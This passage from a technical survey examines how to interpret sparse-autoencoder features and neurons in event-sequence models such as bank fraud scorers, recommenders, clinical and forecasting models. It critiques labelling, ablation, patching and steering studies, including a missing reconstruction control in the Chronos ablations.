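| Crime | 0.29 | 0.64 | 34% | 20% |
| Average of 19 genres | 0.44 | 0.75 | 57% | 15% |

"Horror" is a reasonable name for its feature because the activation accounts for 50% of the variance in whether a film is a horror film. The "Crime" feature's activation has a correlation of 0.29 with whether a film is a crime film, so it accounts for only 8% of the variance, which is too little to justify the name.

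The researchers prefer correlation to ROC-AUC because ROC-AUC can be high despite many false alarms when an attribute is rare. Suppose 1% of a bank's payments are for gambling, and an SAE feature is active on all of them and on 5% of other payments. Its ROC-AUC is 0.975, even though only one in six of the payments it is active on is for gambling. Its correlation with gambling is 0.40, which better reflects the false alarms.

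A linear probe for genre, fitted on the same activations, reached an average correlation of 0.70, so the model's 64 numbers held much more information about genre than any single SAE feature did. The SAE's code was also less sparse than the name suggests, with an average of 102 active features, more than the 64 numbers they replaced. SAE features matched broad genres worst, apparently because the SAE splits them among several narrower features. In the music data, one of the model's 64 numbers matched pop, the most common genre, much better than any SAE feature did. A bank might similarly find no feature for "card payment" but a clear one for a single chain of shops.

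Matching features to catalogue data can identify only concepts that the catalogue records. Besides genres, the researchers checked titles, languages and release years, and found SAE features for Japanese anime, films from the 1980s and the *Star Wars* series. Two other features each responded almost entirely to one *Star Wars* film. These single-film features are weak evidence of learning, because even an untrained network assigns each film its own vector, and a dictionary of 2,048 entries has room for many popular films.

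A bank's catalogue would include merchant categories, countries and payment channels. It would probably have no column for "small online payment minutes before a large one", although fraud teams care a lot about that pattern. The bank could compute this column for every payment and match features against it, but an analyst who can write that rule has already named the concept and could simply fit a probe. Matching is more useful for sorting features, because a program can compare thousands of them with hundreds of columns in one pass, leaving analysts to study those that match nothing.

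### Inputs with known properties

Another approach is to generate inputs with known properties. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) uses synthetic series with trends, seasonal cycles, sudden level shifts, various frequencies and noise. Mishra ran these through the time-series model Chronos, trained SAEs at six points in the model, and correlated each SAE feature's activation with each property. Mishra then named each feature after the property with the highest correlation, or left it "unknown" if no correlation was high enough.

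Of 49,152 SAE features, 17.2% got one of the ten names. The share ranged from 3.1% in the middle of the decoder, the half of the model that writes the forecast, to 59.8% in the last layer of the encoder, the half that reads the input. A comparison with Mishra's figures for how many features were active at all suggests an explanation:

| Encoder layer | Features with a name | Active features |
|---|---|---|
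| 5 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 11 | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| 23 | 59.8% | 54.0% |

The named and active shares in the two columns are nearly equal, though the named share can be higher if the two counts come from different inputs. Most unnamed features in the encoder were therefore probably inactive, and almost every active feature got a name. If so, the threshold excluded very little, and the percentages of named features measure how much of each dictionary was in use rather than how much of it anyone understands.

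Some of the names also look doubtful. In layer 11, 1,024 features were labeled "upward level shift" and fewer than ten "downward level shift". There is no obvious reason for a forecasting model to have over a hundred times as many features for rises as for falls. Values are high after an upward shift, so a feature that responds to any high value could get the same label. Testing the features on series that stay high throughout would distinguish those that detect shifts from those that respond to high values. Mishra describes the labels as heuristic. Ablating individual features made the forecasts worse, which is evidence that the model uses those features but doesn't show that their names are right.

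Paired inputs would allow a stricter test. On the invented card, a tester could delete payment 4, the €1 charge, and see which SAE features weaken at payment 5, the €899 purchase. They could then restore the charge and change one detail at a time. If one of those features stays active when the charge is raised to €5, but not when it is moved to another shop or a day earlier, then "small charge at the same shop just before" is a fair description of the feature, even if no catalogue contains it.

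The tester still has to think of the right edits. An edit can also create a history that no real customer would have, and a feature's response to such a history may mean little. A name based on edited histories should therefore also predict the feature's activations on real histories.

### Descriptions by language models and experts

If someone can decode the records, a language model or an expert can read them and propose a name for the feature. Recommenders are an easy case because an item number maps to a film or musician that a language model can already describe.

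Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, did this for two simple recommenders of films and music. These models have no sequence of events, only an embedding for each user and each item. The researchers trained SAEs on the embeddings and added a term to the loss:

prediction loss = average of (original score − score from the rebuilt embeddings)²,

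where the score is the recommender's estimate of how well a user and an item match. This term gives more weight to variation that affects the score. Without it, the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the original recommendations poorly. With too much weight on it, the SAE features became less coherent. A bank could use its default score in the same way, which might stop an SAE from discarding the amount of a payment.

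GPT-4.5 examined the items that most strongly activated each SAE feature and named the feature if they had a common theme. To check the names, Arviv and colleagues counted how many of these items had the corresponding genre in the catalogue. For Comedy and Horror in one film model, all of the top 50 films did. The match for Country music is less convincing. All of the top 10 artists matched in both music models, but only 56% of the top 50 did in one and 40% in the other. These lower figures may partly reflect missing tags. Arviv and colleagues still list Country among their near-perfect matches.

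These percentages also need a base rate. If 60% of a bank's payments are online, the label "online payment" is hardly informative for a feature whose top payments are 65% online. The same problem affects *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 to name 50 SAE features of a recommender for Amazon's fashion products. Features 0 to 21 generally got broad labels such as "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", which fit nearly everything in a fashion catalogue. Six features got labels for women's products, but about 53% of the products the model recommends are for women, so such products could easily dominate a feature's top items by chance.

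One of those six features scored among the lowest on a measure of how close its items are to each other in the recommender's embedding space. Alfasi and colleagues conclude that a clear label and a tight group of items are different things. They confirmed the six labels by inspecting the top items, which Claude had already used to write the labels. A stronger check would have been to hide some items from Claude and test whether each label predicted the feature's activations on them.

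Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) went further in checking their descriptions in *Glyph*. Their data are CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients, not event histories, but the embeddings are just as hard to read. SAEs trained on these embeddings gave 4,285 features. They tested each feature against 141 later diagnoses, or 604,185 combinations. With that many tests, some features would seem predictive by chance, so they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests and accepted only results with *p* below about 8 × 10⁻⁸. They then used a contrastive method to look for descriptions of the 397 features that passed. When they froze the SAEs and applied them to three other groups of patients, the descriptions still fit, and they again found between 55% and 74% of the associations they could test in each group.

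Later diagnoses are a useful check on a feature's name. If a feature represents cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, patients in whom it is strong should develop liver cancer more often. They did in all four groups, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 for each standard deviation increase in the feature. A bank could likewise test whether a feature labeled "lost job" precedes a drop in deposits.

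Such a test can refute a name but can't establish exactly what a feature means, since many other signs of severe liver disease would also precede liver cancer. Holland and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also report that they could describe some features only by combining several distinct findings. They could not tell whether the original model had mixed these findings, the SAE had failed to separate them, or the conditions tend to occur together. They suggest comparing similar patients in whom the feature is and isn't active. For a fraud model, analysts would look at histories in which a small charge precedes a large purchase but the "card testing" feature stays inactive.

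Glyph also has features that predict disease but don't match any familiar finding. One is labeled only as an "uncharacterized" pattern in the liver and bile ducts. A procedure that required a name for every feature would give such features plausible names, and readers couldn't tell that they match no familiar finding.

Plausible names for features are easy to get. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of tests, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability has a similar problem, because SAEs, probes and other methods can give convincing explanations of networks with random weights. A bank can check for this by running its whole labeling procedure on both its trained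 model and an untrained copy, without telling the labeler which is which. If both get equally many good names, those names are not evidence of what training taught the model.

### A bank whose codes are anonymous

EventGPT's public dataset is a hard case for all of these methods because its codes are anonymous. For example, an outsider who trains an SAE on the model might find a feature that is most active on transactions with subtype 18808.

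Matching a feature against the catalogue would produce a result such as "correlation of 0.8 with subtype 18808". This could be true and repeatable, but the outsider doesn't know what subtype 18808 is. The problem is worse if the feature responds to forty subtypes, because the outsider has only the codes and couldn't tell whether the feature has a single meaning. The bank's staff could see whether the codes are all kinds of restaurant or an arbitrary mixture. The outsider could check whether transactions under the forty codes have similar amounts and timing, but the model learned from those same patterns, so the similarity would not be independent evidence that the codes belong together.

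A language model could still write a fluent description of the rows, perhaps "weekly grocery shopping", without evidence for it. One way to check is to renumber all the codes consistently, so that 18808 becomes 407 everywhere, and have the model describe the rows again. Renumbering doesn't change the customers' behavior, so it shouldn't change a sound description. If "groceries" becomes "fuel", the description wasn't based on the data. For the same reason, an outsider can establish only what doesn't depend on how the bank numbered its codes, including amounts, intervals, order, repetition and which codes occur together.

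Editing histories works best here because the rules for time and amounts are public. The outsider can repeat a transaction every 30 days, then every 23 days, and see when the feature responds. They would have to measure the interval from the timestamps, since the gap tokens restart at every event. If the feature responds to monthly repetition, the outsider can call it "the same kind of transaction about a month later". They can't tell whether the transaction is rent, a salary or a loan payment without the bank's key.

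A program can apply this kind of description to every transaction without a language model as judge, which is an advantage over a label for text. Suppose the monthly rule holds for 800,000 of the 38.8 million transactions, the feature is active on 1 million, and 600,000 transactions are in both groups. The rule then covers 60% of the feature's activations, and the feature is active on 75% of the transactions that fit the rule. The 75% is the feature's sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues could only estimate from generated text. An outsider could publish the rule with both figures, and the bank's staff could then look up the codes and add a name.

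### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Several researchers argued in 2026 that interpreting a language model doesn't require a learned dictionary, because the model's own neurons are readable. Most layers of a transformer contain an MLP block, which expands the activation into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and compresses the result. The neurons are the numbers in the longer vector.

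SAEs became popular partly because individual neurons looked impossible to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the median neuron in a one-layer language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that the field misread the early evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. On this account, a neuron that seems to mix concepts usually started with one and came to detect others linked to it. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

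In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one of the Gospels, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

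In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since random text rarely resembles the passages that activate the neuron. A harder test was to write new text from the description, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

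Even if every neuron has a clear name, a prediction may still be hard to explain because it depends on many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grow, but the largest model still needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

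*Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, a study from Sber, compares SAE features with "neurons", by which it means the 64 coordinates of a layer's output. These are not the units that Cammarata, Anthropic's researchers and Tigges and colleagues studied, so the study conflicts less with the case for neurons than it seems to. In GPTRec on MovieLens, the best SAE feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best neuron. The SAE's correlation was also roughly twice the neurons' in a second film model (0.29 against 0.14) and on music (0.32 against 0.16).

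The difference matters because a developer could rotate the coordinates of a layer's output and undo the rotation in the parts of the network that use it, and the predictions would stay essentially the same. Training therefore puts little pressure on each coordinate to have a meaning of its own. Inside the MLP block, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so rotating the vector first would change the result. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that preserves the choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" when all other units are fixed at their averages. Sets of neurons inside the MLP blocks were about a hundred times smaller than sets of MLP output coordinates. With a better selection method, about 200 neurons were enough.

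The recommender comparison also gives the SAE more chances to match a genre, because it sets the best of 2,048 SAE features against the best of 64 coordinates. In Duan and Qiu's heart recordings, even the best entry of a random dictionary correlated noticeably with the measurements. Sber's result is good evidence that single output coordinates are a poor place to look for genres, but not about neurons inside the MLP blocks. A fairer test would correlate those neurons with the same genres, counting positive and negative activations separately, and compare them with equal numbers of SAE features and random directions. Nobody appears to have published such a test on an event model.

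If neurons in payment models are readable, they would solve the problem of unstable dictionaries, because every team that studies a model works with the same neurons. But a small model's neurons might be less specific. Cammarata trained image networks over a 300-fold range of sizes and found that smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. In a model as small as EventGPT, a neuron might represent card payments in general rather than a particular kind.

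Neurons would still need names, and the methods for naming them also depend on text. Tigges and colleagues' agents worked from passages, and Shone and Dunlap could recognize "John" because it is a word. In EventGPT, anyone could understand a neuron that raises the probability of a certain amount or time gap, but an outsider would again need the bank's key to understand one that raises the probability of subtype 18808.

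## Ablating, patching and steering internal features

An SAE feature can have an accurate name and still make no difference to a score. Suppose two numbers in a customer's embedding both rise with the amount of the last payment, but the fraud head uses only the second. A probe on the first number would predict the fraud score well, but changing that number would not change the score. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use a similar example to explain why watching a model on ordinary inputs can't establish what an intervention will do. If the two numbers always move together, nothing in the data shows which one the head uses.

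In four language models, Guo and colleagues selected SAE features whose activity was associated with the model's confidence in the right answer. They then compared the slope of a linear probe with the output's actual sensitivity to a small push. The sensitivity was typically 3–5% of the slope. When they set single features to zero, an estimate from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes, correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for the probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. In three of the models, about a third of the selected features had an effect that the probe estimated to be zero or close to it. Almost all of these features were never active at the last position, the only one the probe read.

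The same could easily happen with payments. A one-euro test charge forty payments ago may activate an SAE feature at that position and nowhere else, so a probe on the final state would miss it. The gradient would pick it up, but it estimates effects reliably only for small changes. When Guo and colleagues pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, the estimate was off by more than half for most features. To learn the effect of a large edit, a researcher has to make the edit and rerun the model.

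### Two histories that differ in one amount

Ablation must replace the value it removes. Zero is the simplest replacement, but the network may never produce a zero there on real data, so the output can change just because the internal state is unusual. An average over many customers is less extreme. Activation patching uses a value from another real run, which also lets the researcher choose exactly how the inputs to the two runs differ.

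Take the invented card again. History A ends with the €899 purchase, and history B is identical except that the last purchase costs €19. A bank runs both through a model built like EventGPT, with a linear fraud head on the state at the final "now" event. Suppose the head gives A log-odds of 1.0, a fraud probability of 73%, and gives B −3.0, or 5%. The researcher reruns B, copies in one activation from A's run, and computes

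share restored = (patched score − B's score) / (A's score − B's score).

With invented results, the test might look like this:

| Activation copied from A into B | Log-odds | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Payment 4, after any decoder layer | −3.0 | 0% |
| Payment 5, on entering the history decoder | 1.0 | 100% |
| Payment 5, after decoder layer 3 | −0.6 | 60% |
| "Now" event, after decoder layer 3 | −1.8 | 30% |
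| "Now" event, after decoder layer 6 | 1.0 | 100% |

Three of these rows would be the same in any model with this design. The activation at payment 4 can't depend on payment 5, so it is identical in both runs. The new amount enters the history decoder only through the vector for payment 5, and the head reads only the last "now" state. The two rows for layer 3 are the findings, and they show that part of the information about the amount has already moved to the final position. Those two shares needn't add up to 100%, because the later layers combine their inputs nonlinearly.

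The measured effect of a patch also depends on the scale. A patch that brings the log-odds to −1 restores 50% of the difference in log-odds but only 32% of that in probability. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results in language models depend on the measure, the input pair and how large a piece of the network the researcher replaces.

Both histories contain the €1 charge, so this pair can't test whether it affects the fraud score, and the 0% for payment 4 doesn't mean that the charge is irrelevant. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, arguing that the altered input essentially defines the task. To test the charge, a bank would need a pair in which only one history contains it.

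Such pairs are harder to build than pairs of sentences. A linguist can write "the key is" and "the keys are", and any reader can confirm that both are normal English and that the verb should change. Nobody can confirm by eye that a card's history is normal, and there is no agreed answer for how much the fraud score should change. An event's fields also constrain each other. A shop that sells only laptops doesn't take €19 payments, and an €899 purchase may come with an extra identity check that a €19 one wouldn't trigger. Deleting an event is worse, because it also changes the timing. Removing the €1 charge from the card's history would change the gap before the €899 purchase from three minutes to more than two days, so the researcher would be testing two changes at once.

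As a partial check, the bank could use a next-event model to discard edited events with a lower probability than, say, 99% of real ones. This only catches events to which the model has learned to assign a low probability. Matching real customers whose histories differ in little except the last amount is safer, but there may be few such customers.

A poor choice of pairs can also produce precise-looking but meaningless numbers. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried patching the tabular model TabPFN-2.5 on tables where the answer is the square of the sum of 50 columns. Replacing 25 columns with random values raised some answers and lowered others, so the average difference between the two runs was only about −0.05. Dividing by this small difference gave large recovery percentages that changed with the random seed. Shifting ten columns up by 3 instead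 gave a difference of −1.81 and usable results. A bank would have the same problem if a larger payment raised the fraud score for students and lowered it for companies.

### Editing without the reconstruction error

Patching a whole activation can show where information is, but testing one SAE feature requires editing the SAE's encoding and decoding it back into an activation. Setting the feature to zero and replacing the original activation with the decoded one also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct.

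Sainsbury and colleagues avoid this in their clinical model FlatASCEND with what they call delta-mode. In the notation used for the dictionary earlier, it is

*h*′ = *h* + (*b* + *m*₁*f*₁*d*₁ + *m*₂*f*₂*d*₂ + …) − (*b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …),

where *m* is 0 for the features to remove and 1 for the rest. The terms for all the untouched features cancel, so removing feature *j* comes down to *h*′ = *h* − *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ. If the researcher removes nothing, the activation stays exactly as it was.

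In the earlier toy example, the activation was (2.0, 1.5, 0.4), and the sparse code lost the 0.4 that represented the amount. Removing the timing feature from the code and decoding the result gives (2.0, 0, 0), while delta-mode subtracts only that feature's contribution from the original activation and gives (2.0, 0, 0.4). In FlatASCEND, where reconstruction loses roughly 10% at every position, delta-mode cut the noise in the measured odds ratios from ±0.43 to ±0.005.

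Delta-mode also has a limitation, because whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation and still influences the output. If ablating every feature related to amounts leaves a fraud score unchanged, the model may not use amounts, or it may use information about them that the SAE missed.

Sainsbury and colleagues applied the method to warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting and so raises a laboratory value called INR. In simulated futures, FlatASCEND reproduces this rise. They removed the SAE features that respond to high INR results and simulated 200 futures for each of 200 patients in each arm. If the features carry the link between drug and test, removing them should shrink the rise, so the change should be negative. For comparison, they removed 10 to 20 random sets of equally many features:

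| Layer and method | Change with INR features removed | Random sets, average | Random sets, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| 6, delta-mode | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| 9, delta-mode | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| 9, delta-mode, five times as strong | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

The targeted effect was larger than the random average in three of the four conditions, but it was never outside the random range. Counting the first row among those three is generous, because its effect has the wrong sign. An earlier study of the model put the warfarin effect at +0.052, so the change of −0.140 in the last row would reverse the effect instead of removing it, which looks more like general damage.

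Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive and partly blame the quality of the reconstruction. Reconstruction error can explain the first row, but not the other three, because delta-mode removes it. The small number of random sets is a bigger problem. Even if the targeted effect were more extreme than the effect of every random set, the *p*-value would be 1/11 (0.09) with 10 sets and 1/21 (just under 0.05) with 20, so the test had little chance of finding a significant effect. A bank should use several hundred random sets and match them to the targeted features in how often they are active, because a targeted effect can easily look large next to the effect of removing features that are rarely active.

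### The Chronos ablations

The boldest causal claim about a model of sequences comes from the forecasting model Chronos. Mishra removed single SAE features from three layers of the encoder and measured the change in CRPS, an error measure for probability forecasts in which lower is better. All 392 removals made the forecast worse:

| Encoder layer | Features tested | Mean rise in error | Median | Largest | Standard deviation |
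|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| 23, more data | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

Mishra concludes that every tested feature encodes information that the model uses, and that the most important features are in the middle of the encoder, where many appear to detect sudden changes.

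The first conclusion doesn't follow, because of the baseline. By Mishra's description, each test set one entry to zero, decoded the rest, put the result into the model, and subtracted the error of the original model. Mishra describes no run with the reconstruction in place and nothing removed. If the baseline was the untouched model, every test measured

rise in error = cost of the reconstruction + effect of the removed feature,

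and the first term is the same for all features in a layer. A large enough reconstruction cost would make all 392 results positive even if no feature mattered.

The sweep of 200 features fits this reading closely. Removing any one of them raised the forecast error by 2.37, give or take 0.03, although they represent things as different as trends, cycles and noise. A shared reconstruction error of about 2.37, with tiny individual effects, explains this far more simply than 200 features that happen to matter almost equally. Mishra's other experiment also supports this reading. If each feature contributed 2.37 independently, removing all 200 together would raise the error by about 470. When Mishra removed them cumulatively, the error went from 3.59 to 3.58. The first measurement in that series already had one feature removed, so it would already have included the reconstruction error, and removing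 the other features did not raise the total.

Mishra suggests instead that the final layer is redundant and that some of its features are unhelpful on the test data. Redundancy would explain why removing many features has little effect, but then removing just one should also have little effect.

The conclusion about the middle layer is better supported. A shared increase in error can't explain why removing one feature in layer 11 raised the error by 38.61 when the median increase was 1.26, or why removing 64 features there raised it from 2.61 to 25.32. Still, the large effects of single features come from a quick configuration with 256 stretches of data and four sampled forecasts for each. In layer 23, that configuration gave a maximum increase of 11.65. With four times as many stretches and twice as many forecasts, no feature exceeded 2.44. Mishra reran only layer 23 this way, so the ranking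 of individual features in layer 11 is uncertain. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reply or a rerun with the missing control.

Replacing a layer with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction, without editing any features, is an easy control to run, and other studies include it. The Sber paper *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* reports that reconstruction alone lowered ranking quality from 0.100 to 0.098. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, runs the same control on PatchTST, a small forecasting transformer. Reconstruction alone raised the error by about 2–3% on electricity data and by well under 1% on weather data. Multiplying the ten most active SAE features by five then moved the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations on average. Yıldırım measures this change against the untouched model's forecasts, so any reconstruction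 error would only inflate it, which strengthens the finding that the edit had little effect.

Yıldırım concludes that a network can forecast well on standard benchmarks without packing many overlapping properties into its activations. This suggests that there may be few separate features to find on simple series. The PatchTST in this study had only one layer and at most 128 dimensions, so the result doesn't refute what Mishra found in a model with 710 million parameters.

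### Heads and layers in tabular models

An intervention doesn't need a dictionary if it targets parts that the network already has. Gupta and colleagues tested the attention heads of TabPFN-2.5, the components that determine which other positions a position takes information from. The regression version of the model has 18 layers with three attention heads each for exchanging information between columns. One set of tables followed *y* = *a·b* + *c*, and the other was the squared sum of 50 columns. The largest effects, in standard deviations, with the layer in brackets, were:

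| Attention head | *a·b* + *c*, patching | *a·b* + *c*, ablation | Squared sum, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 (13) | 0.015 (13) | 0.023 (15) |
| 1 | 0.196 (12) | 0.016 (12) | 0.035 (17) |
| 2 | 0.228 (6) | 0.076 (0) | 0.074 (16) |

Patching and ablation gave different results. On the first task, the three heads looked about equally important under patching, but under ablation head 2 had about five times the effect of the others, and in a different layer. Patching tests whether a head's output is enough to restore part of the original answer, while ablation tests whether the model can work without it. A bank that used only one of these methods could easily identify the wrong component.

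Attention patterns did not reliably show which heads mattered. In layer 0, attention in heads 0 and 2 was concentrated on a few positions, but removing head 0 had almost no effect.

In Gupta and colleagues' results, head 2 in layer 0 mattered on both tasks, with effects of 0.076 and 0.066. This finding is firmer than their description of head 2 as one dominant head whose most important layer shifts from 0 to 16 with the task. Heads in different layers have separate weights, and their numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so head 2 in layer 0 and head 2 in layer 16 are unrelated components.

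Two more of the study's results need a different interpretation. Copying an entire layer's state restored about 100% of the answer at every layer, which Gupta and colleagues take as a sign that the representation is highly distributed. But this would happen in any network, because everything after a layer depends only on that layer's state. They also patched and ablated blocks of columns, which they label *a*, *b* and *c*, and found that removing block *c* changed the prediction by only 1%. This is hard to believe if the block contains *c*, which accounts for half the variance of *a·b* + *c*. According to the paper, TabPFN expands the three columns to seven, adding transformed copies and an identifying code, and packs them into blocks of three. The blocks therefore can't be *a*, *b* and *c*. If the identifying code comes last, the third block contains only that code, and a 1% change is unsurprising.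 The same mistake is easy to make with payment models that merge several fields into one vector.

Whole layers are easier to remove than heads. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, studied six tabular models on 49 classification tasks, 15 from one benchmark and 34 small ones from another. They trained a separate copy of the model's decoder for each layer, so that they could get a prediction after any layer. These decoders were accurate from early layers on, including layers where the original decoder still did badly, so the information was present before the original decoder could use it. As with any probe, though, a trained decoder may compute part of the prediction itself.

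Balef and colleagues then skipped, repeated and swapped layers. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one often did little or none. Swapping neighboring layers did more damage than it does in language models. To find out why skipping middle and late layers did so little harm, they used the decoders to follow the prediction after the skipped layer. Accuracy often dropped right after that layer and then recovered over the following ones, most clearly in TabPFN v2. Researchers call this self-repair, and it also occurs in language models.

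Self-repair complicates every ablation test. If a bank removes the part of its model that represents a customer's neighborhood and the default-risk score barely changes, later layers may have rebuilt the same information from merchant locations. The bank can look for this by fitting a copy of its default-prediction head after each layer and checking for a dip that later layers reverse. It can also remove several suspected components together.

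The layers of these models seem to do similar work. Balef and colleagues trained a small model with one layer that runs up to six times, and it performed about as well as a six-layer version with five times as many parameters. A one-layer model that ran the layer only once was clearly worse. In networks like these, there may be no good way to say which layer performs a given computation.

### Steering recommendations

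Recommenders are a good place to try steering because anyone can read a list of films.

In the Sber study, the researchers set the activation of one SAE feature at the last step of a user's history and rebuilt the layer from the edited code. They had used the genre catalogue to match the feature to science fiction. One user's list was mainly action films and thrillers. Setting the feature to +2 added several science-fiction films, and at +5 every film was science fiction. Many of these were also action films or thrillers, so the list still reflected the user's other tastes. For a science-fiction fan, a setting of 0 removed some of the genre from the list and −2 removed all of it. SAE features are never negative on real data and few real activations reach +5, so the −2 and +5 settings put the model in states that don't normally occur.

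The effect held across users. For five genres, the researchers tried every whole-number setting from −10 to +10, and the genre's share of the top ten rose steadily with the setting. They measured ranking quality by how high the model placed the film that the user watched next. Settings from −2 to +2 mostly reduced it by less than 10%, but settings beyond 5 in either direction could reduce it a lot. This measure is rather unfair to steering, because someone who asks for science fiction tonight may not want what they would otherwise have watched. It also doesn't show whether they would like the science fiction they got.

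The researchers also steered with a supervised linear probe for each genre, adding its direction to the layer, and this worked about as well as the SAE. The two methods were close for science fiction, action and fantasy, while the probe was better for children's films and the SAE was better for westerns. This is a respectable result for the SAE, which needs no labels, but a company whose catalogue is already labelled by genre doesn't need an SAE to steer by genre.

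Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, steer differently. Their recommenders ignore the order of events and compress the set of films or songs that a user liked into one vector. They scale the user's sparse code *z* so that its values add up to 1, then mix in one chosen feature:

new code = (1 − *α*)*z* + *α* × (1 for the chosen feature, 0 for all others).

If a user has three active features at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, steering with *α* = 0.15 scales them to 0.425, 0.255 and 0.17 and adds the new feature at 0.15. A given *α* therefore represents the same steering strength for every user, and the existing features keep their relative proportions. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films, boosting the "David Lynch" feature at this strength added *Mulholland Drive* to the recommendations, and boosting "love story" added *Casablanca* and *Titanic*.

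Spišák and colleagues also tested whether steering works in general. They held back part of each user's history and steered toward the kind of film that stood out in it. With ELSA, a linear recommender, a steering strength of 0.1 moved the recommendations toward that kind of film while keeping them relevant. With MultVAE, a deeper model, steering failed completely under one method of choosing the feature, because many tags were matched to the same few features. Another method worked better, but the results were still worse than ELSA's.

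The failure occurred even though MultVAE's SAE features responded more selectively to tags than ELSA's did. Reconstruction was the better warning sign. With 32 active features, the SAE preserved 95% of ELSA's recall, the share of held-back films that it found, whereas MultVAE's embeddings were hard to reconstruct without losing accuracy. A team that wants to steer should check reconstruction and the steered outputs before trusting the features' names.

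In TabPFN-2.5, steering failed for a different reason. Gupta and colleagues averaged the difference between activations on tables with *y* = *a·b* + *c* and on tables with *b* set to zero, then added this direction to new runs. This improved predictions by 0.0%, no better than a random direction. They attribute the failure to the architecture, since TabPFN works out each task afresh from the example rows and may have no fixed direction for "multiply". The target would also be hard to steer in any model, because the missing term *a·b* is positive for half the rows and negative for the other half, while steering adds the same vector to all of them. Adding a fixed vector is much better suited to a uniform change, such as "more science fiction", than to a relation between two fields.

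### Steering a credit or fraud score

Steering has been tried on time series forecasting models, which output numbers. *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models* (2024) describes adding a direction for periodicity so that a model forecasts waves from a flat series, and *EIDOS* (2026) steers a newer model toward trends and cycles. A person can look at the forecast curve and see whether it has become a plausible wave. Steering is harder to check in a model that outputs a single credit score, because almost any intervention will move the score.

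With a linear head, steering the embedding shifts every customer's log-odds by the same amount. Customers keep their order whether the direction is named "unstable income" or "gambling", so steering has the same effect on decisions as moving the cutoff. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with a default risk above 10%, and steering adds 0.5 to the log-odds. A customer at 8% moves to 12.5% and is refused. The lender would have refused the same people by leaving the scores alone and lowering the cutoff to 6.3%.

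Steering is more useful inside the network, where later layers can react differently to the same push in different histories. If adding a "regular salary" direction to the activations lowers the predicted risk much more than adding random directions of the same length, the score depends on something along that direction. The score alone doesn't show side effects, so the bank should also check the model's other outputs. For example, the same push should make a salary payment more likely in the next-event forecast around payday. If the forecast becomes incoherent, the push has disrupted the model, and the change in the score is no longer informative.

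Several studies apply such tests to protected traits, mostly in language models. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes an experiment on a language model that makes credit decisions. The experiment adds the average difference in activations between demographic groups to the model's activations, at many layers and strengths, and counts how many decisions flip. For a bank, that count depends heavily on how many applicants are near the cutoff. The intervention could raise every woman's predicted risk without flipping any decisions that month, so the bank should also report the change in log-odds.

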